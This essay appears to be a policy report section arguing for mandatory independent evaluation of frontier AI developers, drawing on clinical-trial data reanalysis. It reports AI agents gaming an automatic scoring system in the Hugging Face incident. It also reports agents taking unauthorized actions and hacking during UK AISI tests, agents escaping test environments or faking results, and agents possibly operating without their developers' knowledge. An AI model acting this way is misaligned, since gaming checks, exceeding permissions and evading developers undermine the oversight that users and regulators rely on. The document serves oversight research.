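In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new security flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then showed that attackers could exploit them, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against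 biological misuse. OpenAI was describing partnerships it was proud of, so its account may leave out less flattering episodes. Still, the fix was much faster than the correction of Study 329, whose journal took 24 years to attach a warning to the article.

Outside investigators changed the understanding of what happened in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI investigated the whole incident itself and asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine one week of it. Many media accounts had assumed that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The outside team found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scoring system (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A developer that believed the first explanation might guard the answers better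 without fixing the real problem. One weakness of the finding is that the team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues call "often-unreliable".

### Does any study give a rate?

No study estimates how often outsiders contradict developers' safety conclusions. The nearest figures concern scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

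*Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered public results for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score. Among the remaining 900 or so, scores from different parties differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Among individual metrics that several organizations had reported, the share was 52% (94 of 181). These two figures use different units and are too far apart to give a rate of disagreement. They also don't show who was right, since two careful testers can get different scores by using different settings. For 96.5% of results, the public record lacks at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

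Epoch AI, a research group, reran one benchmark of difficult science questions on the best available model from each of eight developers. None of the eight reported scores, seven of which came from the developers themselves, differed significantly from Epoch's. Six of those seven were slightly higher, and the average gap was 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. For a single model, the test could detect only gaps of about four to six points or more. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* found that developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average across 194 comparisons, but it combined three sources of data that may not have tested the models in the same way.

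Rerunning a benchmark can expose an inflated score, but a correct score doesn't show that the model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, also describes "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders test a safety claim with methods they choose themselves. These assessments correspond to the kind of reanalysis that most often changed a trial's conclusion, but nobody has counted their results.

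*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with published weights and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation. Outsiders can already test these models, so lack of access cannot fully explain why the other reports included none.

### Which trial findings carry over?

Few applicants for trial data set out to check a published result, and probably few applicants for AI developers' data will either. If OpenAI receives 35 applications a year for its internal data, the rough estimate in the previous section, and between 0.7% and 4.4% of them are for checks, as on the trial platforms, it can expect between one such application every four years and three every two years. These figures are a better guide to how many people will repeat a developer's own tests than to how many will look for dangers the developer missed, because new faults are easier to publish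 than repeated tests.

A model can go out of date during even a quick review. METR began its review of the research-automation report on 6 March 2026 and published it nine weeks later. In that time, Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. If a developer replaces a model after a year, a nine-week review starting at its release can inform nearly ten months of its use. If the evaluator first had to wait 253 days for access, the median wait for data in Siebert's reanalyses, less than four months would remain, and the analysis would still have to be done. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

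Some findings remain useful after a model is retired. If evaluators discover that a company's monitoring system misses a kind of misbehaviour, the company can use that knowledge for its next model too. Researchers studying how a type of training affects behaviour may also learn from a retired model, as heart researchers learned from the digoxin trial long after it ended. A law could allow a slow application process for such research and still require quick access for checks on models in use.

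Many trial projects lead to no paper, but that is a weaker objection to giving AI evaluators access. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found, which would have protected users even if nobody had written about the work. Publication still matters when a developer disputes a finding or does nothing about it. Any measure of the value of access would therefore need to include both repairs and published warnings that a company ignored.

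The trial finding that applies least well to AI models is that most checked results hold. A trial's dataset has a fixed number of rows, so two teams that follow the same plan should get nearly the same answer. Evaluators can test only a tiny sample of a model's behaviour, because it can receive endlessly many inputs. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 uses. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests that resemble ordinary use has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet a million uses would produce about 100. If the developer also saw no failures, the matching results would show only that both had tested too little.

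Evaluators who search for failures usually find some. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Few developers would claim that their safeguards are perfect, so finding a vulnerability doesn't necessarily show that a developer's claim was false. The effort needed to get past the safeguards is more informative. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort for one of two models released six months apart as for the other.

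Evaluators with an unlimited choice of tests can also raise false alarms, because anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually get an alarming answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that deeper access and more time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. This is plausible, because evaluators could examine why an alarming answer appeared and how often it recurs. Registering the main tests in advance would also help, as long as evaluators could still investigate unexpected results and report them separately.

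AI developers' safety claims also receive less scrutiny than drug trials do, since no regulator routinely repeats the developers' analyses. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and UK AISI published its own evaluation. But outsiders could not reproduce Anthropic's safety claims, because it redacted important sections and relied heavily on internal methods. Errors may well be more common in AI safety claims than in drug trials, therefore, but nobody has measured how common they are.

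The most consequential trial reversals came from determined or commissioned teams, and so did all the AI findings described above that needed a developer's cooperation. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers had given hardly anyone else the necessary access. Until ordinary applicants can study the same systems, we can't compare their findings with those of selected teams.

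Testing AI agents also carries a risk that trial platforms don't have, because an agent may act on the outside world during a test. Someone who reruns a trial's analysis can harm people only by misusing the records or publishing a mistake. In July 2026, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in 10 of its own 122 test runs, some of which involved real external systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. YODA's record of no known harms is therefore little reassurance about tests of AI agents, and evaluators will need secure places to run those tests.

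### The case for a mandate

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot solve the problem, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Someone independent therefore has to see the confidential evidence. When access is voluntary, developers can influence what evaluators ask, when they do the work and what the public learns. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, so they would benefit from a mandate, but METR's experience supports the argument.

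METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin to operate without their developers' knowledge. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to shut down. METR was unusually frank about the terms of the assessment. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. The companies could redact confidential information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions.

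OpenAI's standard terms give it even more control. Contract extracts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the results. Even so, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. If companies with bad results withdraw or withhold approval, the published evaluations will look too favourable, just as published trials did when companies could leave failed trials unpublished.

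Defenders of voluntary access can reply that a law can force a company to grant access but can't make it helpful. Evaluators learn a great deal from staff who explain how a system works, and a company under legal compulsion may answer only the questions it has to. People also ignored many of the rules in the trial record, but mostly where nobody enforced them, and Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. The objection is a good reason to give evaluators access to systems and documents as well as staff, but not to let the company decide whether an evaluation takes place.

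### The case that a mandate would yield little

Opponents can argue that a mandate would grant access without increasing the number of people able to use it. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Developers already work with several of them, and METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews. On this view, a law would mostly produce paperwork about models that developers were about to replace, and would give more people a chance to leak valuable secrets.

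This argument is strong against a law that only lets researchers apply for access, but weaker against one that requires developers to pay for regular checks, because that law would create steady work for evaluators and give more organizations a reason to train them. Rapid growth in auditing would also carry risks. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but worry that they could become "a checkbox exercise", and want an official body to oversee the auditors.

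A review can also be valuable when it agrees with the developer's conclusion. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research only because it had other evidence, some of it from months of public use. A developer deciding whether to release a more capable model will not yet have evidence from public use. If it relies on another survey whose most reassuring answer is "below 50%", it could reach the wrong conclusion by the same reasoning that led to the right one for Opus 4.6. Correcting the method before then may be more valuable than overturning a single conclusion.

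### What the record favours in a mandate

The table shows which recommendations rest on evidence from trials and which rest on analogy. Even the trial evidence is mostly observational, and none of it tests these rules on AI developers.

| Recommendation | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assign and fund checks | Volunteers rarely check; regulators and commissioned teams do | Trial evidence |
| Let a central body decide requests | Outsiders made more use of studies from the funder with a central repository | Trial evidence, from a weak comparison |
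| Record plans and thresholds before testing | A dated plan helped to distinguish a change of method from selective reporting | Trial evidence |
| Publish requests, refusals and results | Platform records revealed withdrawals, rare checks and changed plans | Trial evidence that the records are useful, not that they change behaviour |
| Set short deadlines | Trial researchers waited months or years; models change faster | Analogy, since no platform has tested deadlines |
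| Keep evaluators on site continuously | Other industries use on-site inspectors | Analogy |
| Keep retired models available for checks | The rosiglitazone team lost its files before it could answer criticism | Analogy from one case |

Assigned checking has the best support. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside each developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. That would produce at least four reports a year on each developer regardless of outside interest, whereas the trial figures imply at most one or two checks a year under an open right to apply. Under the proposal, the developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that failed, to the government.

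Who chooses and pays the evaluators also matters. Brundage and colleagues want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The rhBMP-2 reviews suggest one arrangement, in which the company provides the data and a university recruits two teams to work separately.

A central body could run such a scheme, but not in the way the heart institute runs its repository. A repository can give researchers copies of a trial's data, whereas a leading model is a valuable secret and needs a great deal of computing power to run, so the developer would probably have to host the work. The central body could still decide who gets access, settle disputes over scope and stop a company from refusing a request because it dislikes the question. *The BMJ*'s rule was weak because it left decisions about access to the data's owner.

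Deadlines should cover each step a developer can delay, including deciding on access, delivering the necessary systems and commenting on a draft. Vivli gives companies 30 days to comment on a manuscript, while METR sent the four companies its draft one week before publication. The shorter period suits AI better, although a long technical report may need more time. Evaluators also need a deadline, because quick access is of little use if the results appear a year later.

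Investigating serious incidents should be a separate assignment. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, and it wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of break-ins by its own models during security tests. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's, which allowed only a week, but they still depended on Anthropic's consent.

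Published counts would need common definitions. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, METR and other reviewers examined OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain the model for dangerous uses. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table of implemented recommendations adds up to eight. The difference is small, but a regulator that counted only what companies reported would miss it. OpenAI had also limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, so the count leaves out any larger problems METR might otherwise have raised.

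The same review shows why thresholds should be on record before testing begins. METR asked OpenAI what results would lead it to classify a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. Outsiders can't tell whether the company kept to them, just as they can't check the analysis plan that GSK never produced for Study 329. A developer could lodge its thresholds with the central body, which could confirm afterwards whether the company had changed them. The body could keep the thresholds confidential if publishing them would help an attacker.
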